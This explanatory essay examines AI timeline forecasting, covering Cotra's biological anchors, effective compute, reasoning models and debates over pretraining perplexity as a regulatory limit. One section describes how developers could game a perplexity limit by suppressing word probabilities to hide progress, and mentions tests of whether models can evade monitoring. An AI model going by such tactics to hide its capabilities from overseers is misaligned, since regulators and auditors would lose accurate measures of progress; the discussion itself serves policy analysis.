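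The explanation is how developers divide the compute. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to improve models with larger amounts of post-training, which produced the "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering.

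Epoch AI estimates that these methods give the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million without spending more on post-training. The factor of ten is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because post-training experiments are slower and more expensive on larger models and competitors were ahead in coding. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a forecaster tracking all development compute would have seen no reversal.

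Scaling up pretraining still improved performance. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates the trend in performance from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, a period too short for methods to change much. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as that trend predicts. But reinforcement learning had become a way to improve performance with much less compute.

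GPT-5 was also less of an exception than it appears. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the largest training runs were growing 5x a year, which would compound to more than 50x.

### Where the link stands in late 2026

Epoch AI expected the old pattern to return. Post-training had taken little extra compute to expand because it started from a small base. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites, it catches up with pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training doubles total training compute, and further tripling takes nearly as much compute as tripling everything. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) mentions that developers said early that year they could keep up the pace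 for only one or two more years.

Pretraining did start to improve quickly again. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, measured after pretraining and before post-training. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

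log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n) / n

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a better model scores lower.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and reasoning. The score, for which lower is better, then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

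This need not mean that training compute is growing faster. OpenAI's chart shows dates, not FLOP, so the gains could have come from larger runs, better methods or better data. Anthropic's figures point towards methods and data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's December disclosure that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of what Grok 4 used in 2025. More compute still makes a better model if the developer changes nothing else, but raw training FLOP is now a poor guide to which of two developers has the better model.

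### A small kink or a different relationship

Alexander acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten that something changed around 2024, but calls it a kink and thinks it was probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's estimate supports this if the change happened only once. A tenfold saving in pretraining is one order of magnitude, which brings the forecast date forward by two and a half years at Cotra's growth rate, or by eleven months if compute grows 12x a year.

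A reply to Alexander on LessWrong argued that the change explains much of the recent speed-up. It estimated that GPT-5 was less than about one order of magnitude larger than GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had grown by two. Cotra's model relied solely on the relationship between training compute and capability, so a change in that relationship would undermine the model even if "paradigm shift" is too strong a term.

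The two sides are partly answering different questions. Alexander asks why Cotra's date was late, and he is right that reasoning models were not the main cause. The 2024 study that found algorithms improving 3x a year covers only models up to 2023, so the rate she assumed was already too slow before the first reasoning model came out. Whether her model still works for the years ahead depends on if reasoning models gave progress a one-time boost or made it permanently faster.

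There is some evidence that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If effective compute growth had also doubled, the remaining wait would be half as long. But a rapid expansion of post-training from a very small base would also look like a higher growth rate for a year or two, so we can't tell from the data up to 2025 which happened. The acceleration in 2026 doesn't settle it either, because pretraining improved at the same time.

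Computation at answer time also complicates the forecast. Reasoning models get better results when they think for longer, so a developer can reach a given capability level with a smaller training run. But someone has to pay for the thinking each time the model is used. At Cotra's 10^16 FLOP per second, an hour of thinking takes 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which would have cost about $36 in 2020 at her corrected price. If the model needs ten hours to do what a person does in one, it costs $360, which is probably more than the person's pay.

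Another LessWrong user defended Cotra on these grounds. He thought that answer-time compute had advanced the field by about two years at almost no extra cost, but that it soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute outside narrow domains. This argument weakens over time as the price of computation falls. Still, TAI is defined by its economic effects, and a capable model that is too expensive to run would not have them. Cotra calculates when a project can afford to train the model, but not whether enough customers can afford to run it.

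### Can effective compute fail a test?

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to match a new model, and count the difference as a gain in efficiency. If GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 with less training compute, they conclude that OpenAI's methods improved. Measured this way, capability rises with effective compute by definition. Alexander counts it in Cotra's favour that progress since 2020 has been measurable in effective FLOP and has not required a completely different scale, but almost any kind of progress would have passed this test.

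Forecasters can divide the growth in effective compute since GPT-4 between chips and research in very different ways and still get the same total. A forecaster who multiplies the 5x yearly growth of the largest training runs by 3x for algorithms gets 15x. But two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models had used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6x a year. A second forecaster who starts from that figure and assumes that better methods, including post-training, contributed 10x a year also gets about 15x. Both arrive at the same date, although the first attributes most of the growth to chips and the second to research. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the first would expect effective compute to grow 3x a year and the second 10x.

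A researcher can test the concept of effective compute by estimating the efficiency gain on one set of tasks and using it to predict results on another. Suppose a new training method improves programming scores as much as 100 times more compute would. A model trained with it should then do about as well at legal analysis or biology as an older kind of model with 100 times the compute. If the gain is 100x in programming but there is none in law, no single figure for effective compute describes the model, and a forecaster has to say which tasks the forecast covers. Epoch AI cautions that the compute saved by reasoning methods varies between benchmarks, which suggests that this is already a problem but doesn't show how large it is.

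Effective compute would fail more completely as a measure if no amount of computation could bring older methods up to the new level. Alexander compares this to the aeroplane, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. He thinks Yudkowsky expected a change of this kind in AI, and that none had happened by 2026. Nobody has tried to match a 2026 model by training a giant network with 2020 methods, because it would cost far too much, so Alexander's confidence that no such change had happened is based on extrapolated scaling trends.

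Cotra's anchors can also be tested if the forecaster fixes the efficiency estimates in advance. She gave a 90% probability that TAI would require no more compute than the evolution anchor. If effective compute grows 12x a year, it will reach that anchor's median in 2036. If TAI is still far off well after that, her distribution was probably wrong. But a defender can protect an anchor by revising the efficiency estimates afterwards. Even the lifetime anchor can be reconciled with Grok 4's training run by assuming slow enough algorithmic progress.

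Some people doubt that capability has a scale at all. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down without an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Benchmark scores and similar measures are related to capability but can distort the shape of its growth. This is a serious problem for claims of acceleration, including the one based on Epoch AI's index. Effective compute is less exposed to this problem, because finding the compute at which two methods perform equally well requires only judging that they are equal, not measuring how far apart two unequal models are. It still requires agreement on which tasks to compare.

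We could have a perfect measure of progress and still not know what level of it corresponds to AGI. When Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores, Yudkowsky commented that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The anchors are attempts to predict how much effective compute AGI would take, and perplexity has no equivalent anchors.

### Compute and perplexity as legal limits

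Governments already use training compute as a legal measure. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Thresholds like these lose accuracy even if nobody tries to evade them. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, then after three years a developer needs only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match what used to take 10^26. Anthropic says a rule that applied only to models above 10^26 FLOP would miss some of the most capable models of 2026. Better efficiency is enough to explain these misses, so they are not a strict Goodhart effect.

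A training-compute threshold would be an example of Goodhart's law if developers designed their models around it. They could distil a large model into a smaller one that stays below the limit. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Developers could also use more compute when the model answers questions, which a limit on training does not cover.

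Pachocki proposed perplexity as an alternative. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP here because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms as well as larger runs. Cotra, whose forecast relied on training compute, called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around.

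Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used to show this, where the index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
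|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model of the four. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also considered the measure easy to game. He argued that developers can move the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation, according to a summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Under a limit, they would want the number to look worse than it should. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any word containing that letter, and the negative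 logarithm of zero is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is.

In a subtler version, a developer could make a model give 1% of the correct words a probability of only 10^−10. Each of those words would contribute 23 to the sum, and log-perplexity would rise by about 0.23. On OpenAI's chart, that would hide almost a year and a half of progress at the 2026 rate. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had suppressed. But it may be unclear what counts as gaming if, for example, a company trains its models to predict several words at once for legitimate reasons.

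A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a cobra effect, after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov measured how much progress a limit would leave untouched. He fitted the capability index of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose trained networks are published) to their perplexity and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A limit would therefore slow progress by about half at most, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75% for the share of the speed that remains.

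This estimate comes from a period without any limit. If there were one, developers would presumably move staff and compute from pretraining to post-training, which would speed up progress at a fixed perplexity. Ivanov himself doubts that the result would hold under a limit. The estimate is better evidence that perplexity tracks a good part of capability today than that it would still do so if it became a target.

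Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because a flawed standard can be improved and would slow development in the meantime. They concede that post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Kaplan would instead combine a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with auditors inside the companies checking all three. Developers could try to game these measures too, but gaming several at once while auditors check them is harder than adjusting one number.

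### Detail as a sign of accuracy

Readers of forecasts also use proxies. They can't check a predicted AGI date until it arrives, so they tend to judge a forecast by its length, equations and sources. These features often come with careful work, but an institution can also produce them on demand. One critic of Cotra's report argued on LessWrong that any bureaucracy can get a sincere author to write 169 pages of graphs and modelling assumptions that reach a conclusion nobody finds shocking. He compared real expertise to that of a retired engineer who repairs a machine by marking one spot with chalk, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it.

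Adding detail helps only if it replaces a poor guess with better ones. Suppose an estimate multiplies five independent inputs, each typically off by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM). The typical error of the result is 0.3 × √5 = 0.67 OOM, or a factor of 4.7, which is quite good. But if one input is off by a factor of a million, the typical error is about 6 OOM, and improving the other four makes almost no difference. Cotra's compute requirement could easily be wrong by that much, though long discussions of details such as worm nervous systems may make the result look more reliable.

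The critics also point out that Yudkowsky, who argued against the report, expected earlier dates and now looks closer to the truth. Alexander agrees that Yudkowsky's reasoning for a date before 2050 was basically right: either the existing methods would work soon or someone would find new ones first. But one successful forecast is weak evidence for a method, and a reader in 2020 had no reliable way to tell which expert's intuition to trust.

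Alexander defends explicit models because other people can correct them. He is impressed that changing two of Cotra's inputs, the rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, would have produced a forecast that looks prescient six years later. Such corrections are easier to find in hindsight, because some change to a model with many uncertain inputs will always give the desired date. The correction to algorithmic progress is more convincing than most because it came from measurements unrelated to any AGI date, although it also requires removing her caps.

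Readers could find Cotra's error because she published her spreadsheet and wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. If she had offered only an unexplained intuition that TAI would arrive in 2052, nobody could have corrected it this way. The spreadsheet and the caveat would have been just as useful in a much shorter report.

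## What a model can tell when its key quantity is unknown

Readers could correct Cotra's growth rate once researchers had measured it. Nobody can measure the training requirement for AGI until someone has trained an AGI, and by then the forecast is useless. Yudkowsky concluded that we could learn almost nothing about dates from the model. Karnofsky thought we could still use it to set limits on them.

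### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's 2021 critique is a series of imaginary conversations, first with Moravec and later with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph computing power, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power it saves.

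He compares this to a joke law under which the IQ a person needs to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate the date of destruction without knowing the IQ needed today. Estimating that IQ in five ways and averaging the answers wouldn't help.

Cotra used the brain to estimate the unknown quantity. Yudkowsky objects that machines and brains use resources too differently for the comparison to work. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that the energy comparison sounds sillier than the computation one only because people know how brains and chips use energy, but don't know how a brain uses computation or how the first AGI will.

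Yudkowsky also expects that a machine could manage with less computation than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do one step after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general. This is a reason to think such a design exists, but it doesn't show that anyone will find it soon, and he says he knows far less about the speed of discovery.

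His last premise is that researchers would probably find a better method before a slow route led to AGI. Thirty years is long enough for several big changes in a busy field, and developers look for the cheapest and quickest method. He therefore expects that if AGI arrives in 2040, it will come by a route nobody knew in 2021. The route may be a familiar one if AGI arrives in 2025, but in that case Cotra's model was wrong.

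The OpenPhil character answers that the model already includes algorithmic progress, with the compute requirement halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky tests this against the past and does not believe either of the two results. At that rate, someone using only methods from before the Transformer should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. Someone using 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

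The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, who found a 26-fold advantage for Transformers even at a tiny scale, support him on language models. But a forecaster can still account for a 26-fold gain by assuming faster algorithmic progress. The example of Go is more serious, because perhaps no practical amount of compute would have made the old methods work.

Christiano described a similar case in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000. But if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, software matters far more, because the old programs basically can't reach that level by using more compute. So whether compute can replace knowledge depends on how far the goal is beyond existing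 methods, which nobody knows for AGI.

### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that Cotra never assumed developers would reach TAI by scaling up the methods of 2020. He quotes her explanation that once a project can afford one particular route, somebody may well get there by that route or a cheaper one. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the years in which different routes become workable, then:

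year of TAI = min(t₁, t₂, t₃, …) ≤ t₁

Cotra estimated t₁ for one compute-intensive route. Other routes can only make TAI arrive sooner, so we can put an upper bound on the date without knowing what they are.

Karnofsky considered a single giant training run unlikely. In his post on bounding, he expects AI systems with narrow uses to bring in money, data and attention, and to become gradually broader as their designs improve. At some point, a combination of them automates enough of science to be transformative. He contrasts Cotra's model with climate models, which as he understands them try to include every major influence on temperature. Her model leaves out known influences that will almost certainly matter.

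He also discusses the comparison with electrical power. He would be interested in a forecast based on power use if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines had shown insect-like abilities while using about as much power as an insect's brain, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation meets conditions like these. This is a good reason to prefer computation to power use, but a steady relationship shows only that more computation helps, not how much is enough for AGI.

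An upper bound only has to be an amount of compute that is surely enough, and Yudkowsky doubted that Cotra had found one. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far above GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT could well work, given decades of further innovation. The evidence favours Karnofsky, because developers have since built networks of the same family that are well beyond GPT-4. But they also changed the training methods, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact prediction.

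The OpenPhil character in Yudkowsky's critique points out a tension in his argument. If Cotra's route might not work at all, her date is not an upper bound, but then Yudkowsky can't also call it predictably too late. He concedes "some justice to that" and separates his claim that the method gives very little information about the date from his own view of AI, which makes him think her dates are too late.

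Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates doesn't rule out that current methods are slow and that researchers will fail to find better ones for decades. Karnofsky would not have bet on a new approach dominating by 2040, since neural networks had been a leading contender for most of the history of AI. So far, Yudkowsky has been right that the dates should be earlier, and Karnofsky has been right to doubt that a new approach would take over, because existing methods improved faster than either Cotra or Karnofsky expected.

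### Which bounds hold

Karnofsky gave his own probability of TAI by three dates, along with the range of other people's answers he could sympathise with:

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

An error in the growth rate affects the floor and ceiling of each range differently. If growth is faster than the forecaster assumed, developers reach every anchor sooner, so the floors still hold but the ceilings may not.

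If effective compute grows 12x a year from 2020 and algorithmic progress has no cap, it reaches the median of the evolution anchor in 2036. That would be enough compute to meet the requirement in roughly four fifths of Cotra's distribution, well above Karnofsky's ceiling of 50%. Even in the earlier scenario where growth slows sharply after 2028, developers reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2035. That anchor is close to the median of her whole distribution, so the probability for 2036 is still about one half.

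These are probabilities that someone can afford the compute, not that TAI exists. Karnofsky had warned that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments, which is a reason to choose a probability below the model's figure. Still, the ceiling for 2036 was too low to cover the range of reasonable opinion. Many forecasters now have medians around 2030, a view Karnofsky would have had trouble understanding in 2021.

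His floors for 2060 and 2100 are better supported. They would fail if growth had been much slower than Cotra assumed, or if compute turned out not to be the bottleneck, but the evidence so far suggests neither is true. In the slowdown just described, developers reach even the evolution anchor in 2053.

Such a bound may not be useful for prediction. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay extrapolated hardware progress to conclude that AGI would very probably arrive before about 2150. Another replied that this needs 130 more years of Moore's law, which almost certainly won't happen, so the bound has no predictive power. Cotra's bound was better because it assumed limits to hardware and spending, and half of her distribution still became affordable by 2052.

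Her bound is also less solid than it looks, as Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, argued in another comment under Yudkowsky's essay. If researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever compute they have, they should do at least as well as biology did with the same amount, so the evolution anchor is an upper bound. This argument doesn't support the neural network anchors, which describe today's kind of network at the size of a brain, because that kind of network might stop improving first. At growth of 2.5x a year, the bound from biology alone is therefore about 2064, and the earlier median comes from the weights Cotra gave the other anchors.

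How much a reader learns also depends on what they already believed. Karnofsky was writing for people whose first reaction was that AGI is nowhere near and can be ignored. For them, an argument for a 50% chance by 2060 was a large change from that view. He acknowledged that the report would not change the mind of someone who already expected AGI soon for unrelated reasons, and Yudkowsky is such a person. But Open Philanthropy mainly needed to know the chance of TAI within 10 to 20 years, and an upper bound on the date doesn't limit how high that chance could be.

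### Errors in a Fermi estimate

Some of the report's defenders compare Cotra's calculation to a Fermi estimate, in which someone multiplies several rough guesses to get an unknown number. The method works surprisingly well because errors in different directions partly cancel. If each guess has an independent error with a standard deviation of s₁, s₂ and so on, measured in OOM, the error of the product is:

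s_total = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²)

Five guesses that are each independently off by a factor of two give a typical error of about 4.7x, as in the earlier example. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the error is 2^5, or 32x. Partly correlated errors fall in between, with a typical error of about 15x when the correlation between every pair is 0.5.

One participant in the debate tried the method on the number of car dealerships in the United States. He guessed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that each sale takes two hours of a salesperson's time, and that a dealership has ten salespeople who each spend 2,000 hours a year selling. This gave 6,000 dealerships, but when he looked up the number, it was 60,000. Both of his errors lowered the estimate, and more plausible guesses of four salespeople and five hours per sale raise it to about 37,000.

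He could find this out because somebody had counted the dealerships. His guesses were also about familiar things, so none of them was likely to be wrong by a factor of a million. The formula needs a value of s for every guess, and it can't supply that value if the forecaster doesn't have it.

In Cotra's formula for the neural network anchors, the unknown input is the effective horizon, which could lie anywhere from one second to 10^9 seconds. If every order of magnitude (OOM) in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 9 / √12, or 2.6 OOM. Carlsmith's range for the speed of the brain suggests a further error of about 1 OOM, which becomes 1.8 OOM in the training requirement because a faster model also needs more data. Combining the two errors gives 3.2 OOM, a factor of about 1,500, compared with about 60 if the horizon were known.

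Even 1,500 is too precise, because Cotra set the limits of the horizon's range by what she found plausible, not by measurement. If developers build TAI without relying on feedback at fixed intervals, the horizon has no true value, and widening its range doesn't correct the mistake of assuming it has one.

### When the structure may be wrong

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of posts for researchers in AI governance, separates parametric uncertainty, which is about the value of an input such as the growth rate, from structural uncertainty, which is about whether the model has the right inputs and combines them in the right way. It recommends simulation methods that can handle both. Yudkowsky's main complaint is structural. He thought Cotra's estimates "may not be about properties that the first successful AGI design even has".

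A forecaster can include structural doubt by giving the model a weight w, the probability that its structure is roughly right:

P(TAI by a given year) = w × P(model) + (1 − w) × P(otherwise)

Suppose w, the probability that the model's structure is right, is 0.7. For 2052 the model gives 50%, so the total lies between 35% and 65%, whatever the chance of TAI is if the structure is wrong. For 2030 the model gives about 8%. If the chance of TAI by 2030 is 30% when the structure is wrong, the total is about 15%, nearly twice the model's figure. Structural doubt can therefore matter most for early dates, where the model's probability is so low that a modest contribution from the cases where its structure is wrong can make up most of the total.

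That 30% has to come from judgement, because the model can't provide it. Cotra explicitly reserved 10% for the possibility that the requirement is above all her anchors, but she had no separate category for routes that need less compute. She treated each anchor as standing for many unknown routes of similar difficulty, so only her low anchors covered the less demanding ones.

Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who plans for the future acts as if they had probabilities. He wants people to admit that these probabilities are intuitive and not expect them to be very good. He declined to name a median year, although he thought his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay mentions that he, not entirely seriously, gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

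Christiano asked what method Yudkowsky was comparing Cotra's with. He thought that forecasts like hers had done fairly well in the past, and that someone who says a method never works should name one that works better. This is a fair demand, and Yudkowsky admits that his own early record doesn't help his case. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that takes off by improving itself. But the lack of a better method doesn't make an ungrounded number informative, and sometimes the best available method is too poor to give a useful median.

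### Ranges without a median

A forecaster who distrusts the median can publish a very wide distribution instead. This is an improvement if the distribution accounts for the uncertainty in every input. Cotra's did not, since she used point estimates for growth. Yudkowsky adds that widening a distribution doesn't correct a centre that came from bad reasoning, even though a wide enough range may include the right answer by luck.

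Forecasters can avoid giving readers a number to anchor on by leaving out the median. In the 1993 speech that predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, Vinge also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky considers this range the more serious forecast. An industry analyst who joined the discussion of Cotra's report had faced the same problem in 2015, when his employer wanted an estimate of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars and reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He explained this in the introduction to his report, published no estimate, and spent the rest of the report on how to respond to different outcomes.

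His readers were companies that could wait and see. A funder who must divide a budget this year and treats 2030 and 2060 as equally possible is in effect giving them weights. If the forecaster doesn't supply weights, the funder will probably take the midpoint of the range, which has even less support than Cotra's median.

### Exploratory modelling

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed another approach to such problems. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes models in which people gather knowledge to predict a system from models they use for computational experiments, to reason about a system they don't understand well. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today serve long-term interests across many possible futures, rather than what the future will bring.

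*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (2026) proposes applying exploratory modeling to AI. Its author recalls arguing with friends about whether anyone could keep an advanced AI contained. In 2016 the author learned of a new company, OpenAI, whose branding implied it would not try, and none of the friends had planned for that. The paper therefore suggests that policy organisations generate tens of thousands of scenarios and look for plans that work in nearly all of them.

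The analysts choose a plan and simulate it in every scenario. A search algorithm then looks for the combinations of conditions under which the plan fails. The analysts either revise the plan or keep it and agree on signposts, which are observable events that would trigger a switch to a prepared alternative.

A government can use Cotra's model this way without deciding which anchor is right. Suppose its preparations for AGI will be ready in 2035. If effective compute grows 2.5x a year, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, the basic equation puts AGI before 2035 for any training requirement below about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. At 12x a year, that threshold rises to about 5 × 10^39 FLOP. The preparations would be late only for the lifetime anchor at the slower rate, but for every anchor except evolution at the faster one. The government can't measure the requirement, but it can track the growth rate every year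 and use it as a signpost.

The choice between plans can also depend on less than a full forecast. Suppose a funder scores three ways of spending a safety budget out of 100, depending on when AGI arrives:

| Plan | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2045 | AGI in 2060 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nearly everything now | 90 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Spend evenly until 2060 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Spend steadily, speed up at a signpost | 70 | 65 | 70 | 20 |

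Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for a given AGI date. The flexible plan is best only for 2045, but its regret is never large. If 2045 and 2060 are equally likely, spending everything now has a higher average score than the flexible plan only when the chance of AGI in 2030 is above 58%. The funder then needs to know only whether that chance is above 58%, which is much easier than choosing between 20% and 30%.

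These scores are invented, and in practice people would disagree about them too. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), also from RAND, raises the more general problem that analysts can examine only some of the infinitely many possible models and cases. It therefore recommends that they check how they chose the cases instead of asking whether any single model is correct. The number of scenarios in which a plan works is also not a probability, because an analyst can make late dates look common by adding a hundred variations of the evolution anchor without learning anything about how likely those dates are.

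The 2026 post illustrates the method with the board game Othello, where a player can test a strategy on billions of simulated games. Othello has fixed rules, so the simulations include every kind of position that can arise, but nobody knows the rules by which AGI will arrive. Ten thousand runs of Cotra's model would all have left out AI that speeds up AI research. The post is also a project proposal with no results so far. It acknowledges that organisations sharing one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and that signposts may come too late when companies or governments keep the relevant facts secret. Anthropic's redactions from METR's study are an example of such secrecy.

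Yudkowsky gives similar advice without using a simulation. He writes that people with no special knowledge of the timing need a general policy that works with at most two years of warning. Laws and international agreements usually take longer than that, so much of that work would have to be done before anyone has a reliable date.

### Errors in both directions

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander warns against what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Many critics of Cotra's report noticed that her model might be wrong and concluded that they could keep believing AGI was far away. But an unreliable forecast can place AGI too late as well as too early, and hers now looks too late.

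Yudkowsky's essay attacks a more technical version of the same mistake. A character called Humbali argues that anyone who expects AGI before 2050 might be wrong and should therefore move towards OpenPhil's later and more spread-out distribution. He appeals to entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_n log₂ p_n)

Here p₁ to p_n are the probabilities of the different periods. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. It has very high entropy, but it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which is an extremely confident claim.

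Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that more uncertainty can even make the median earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the 2020s, 15% in the 2030s, 30% in the 2040s, 30% in the 2050s and 20% later. The entropy is 2.13 bits and the median is at the end of the 2040s. If the forecaster moves ten percentage points from the 2050s to the 2020s, the entropy rises to 2.27 bits and the median moves about three years earlier.

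Someone who loses confidence in a model should move back towards what they would have believed without it, and they need separate evidence for that belief. None of this is therefore an argument for early dates. A person who had independent reasons to expect AGI in 2100 could reasonably move their estimate later after discarding Cotra's model. Alexander's warning applies to people who never had such reasons and treated a distant date as the default.

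Forecasters may also have reasons to expect errors in one direction. Yudkowsky argues that knowledge only accumulates, so the compute needed to build AGI by the most efficient known method will tend to fall. Missing data, regulation and slow testing would push errors in the opposite direction. Forecasters have to weigh these specific causes, because the possibility of being wrong does not by itself indicate the direction of the error.

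Alexander uses newer forecasts to make small updates, moving from near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty. This seems about right for beliefs, but some decisions can't be made in small steps. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) observes that people facing deep uncertainty often do nothing. If preparations take ten years, a government that waits for a reliable date before starting them is relying on AGI still being at least ten years away at that point.
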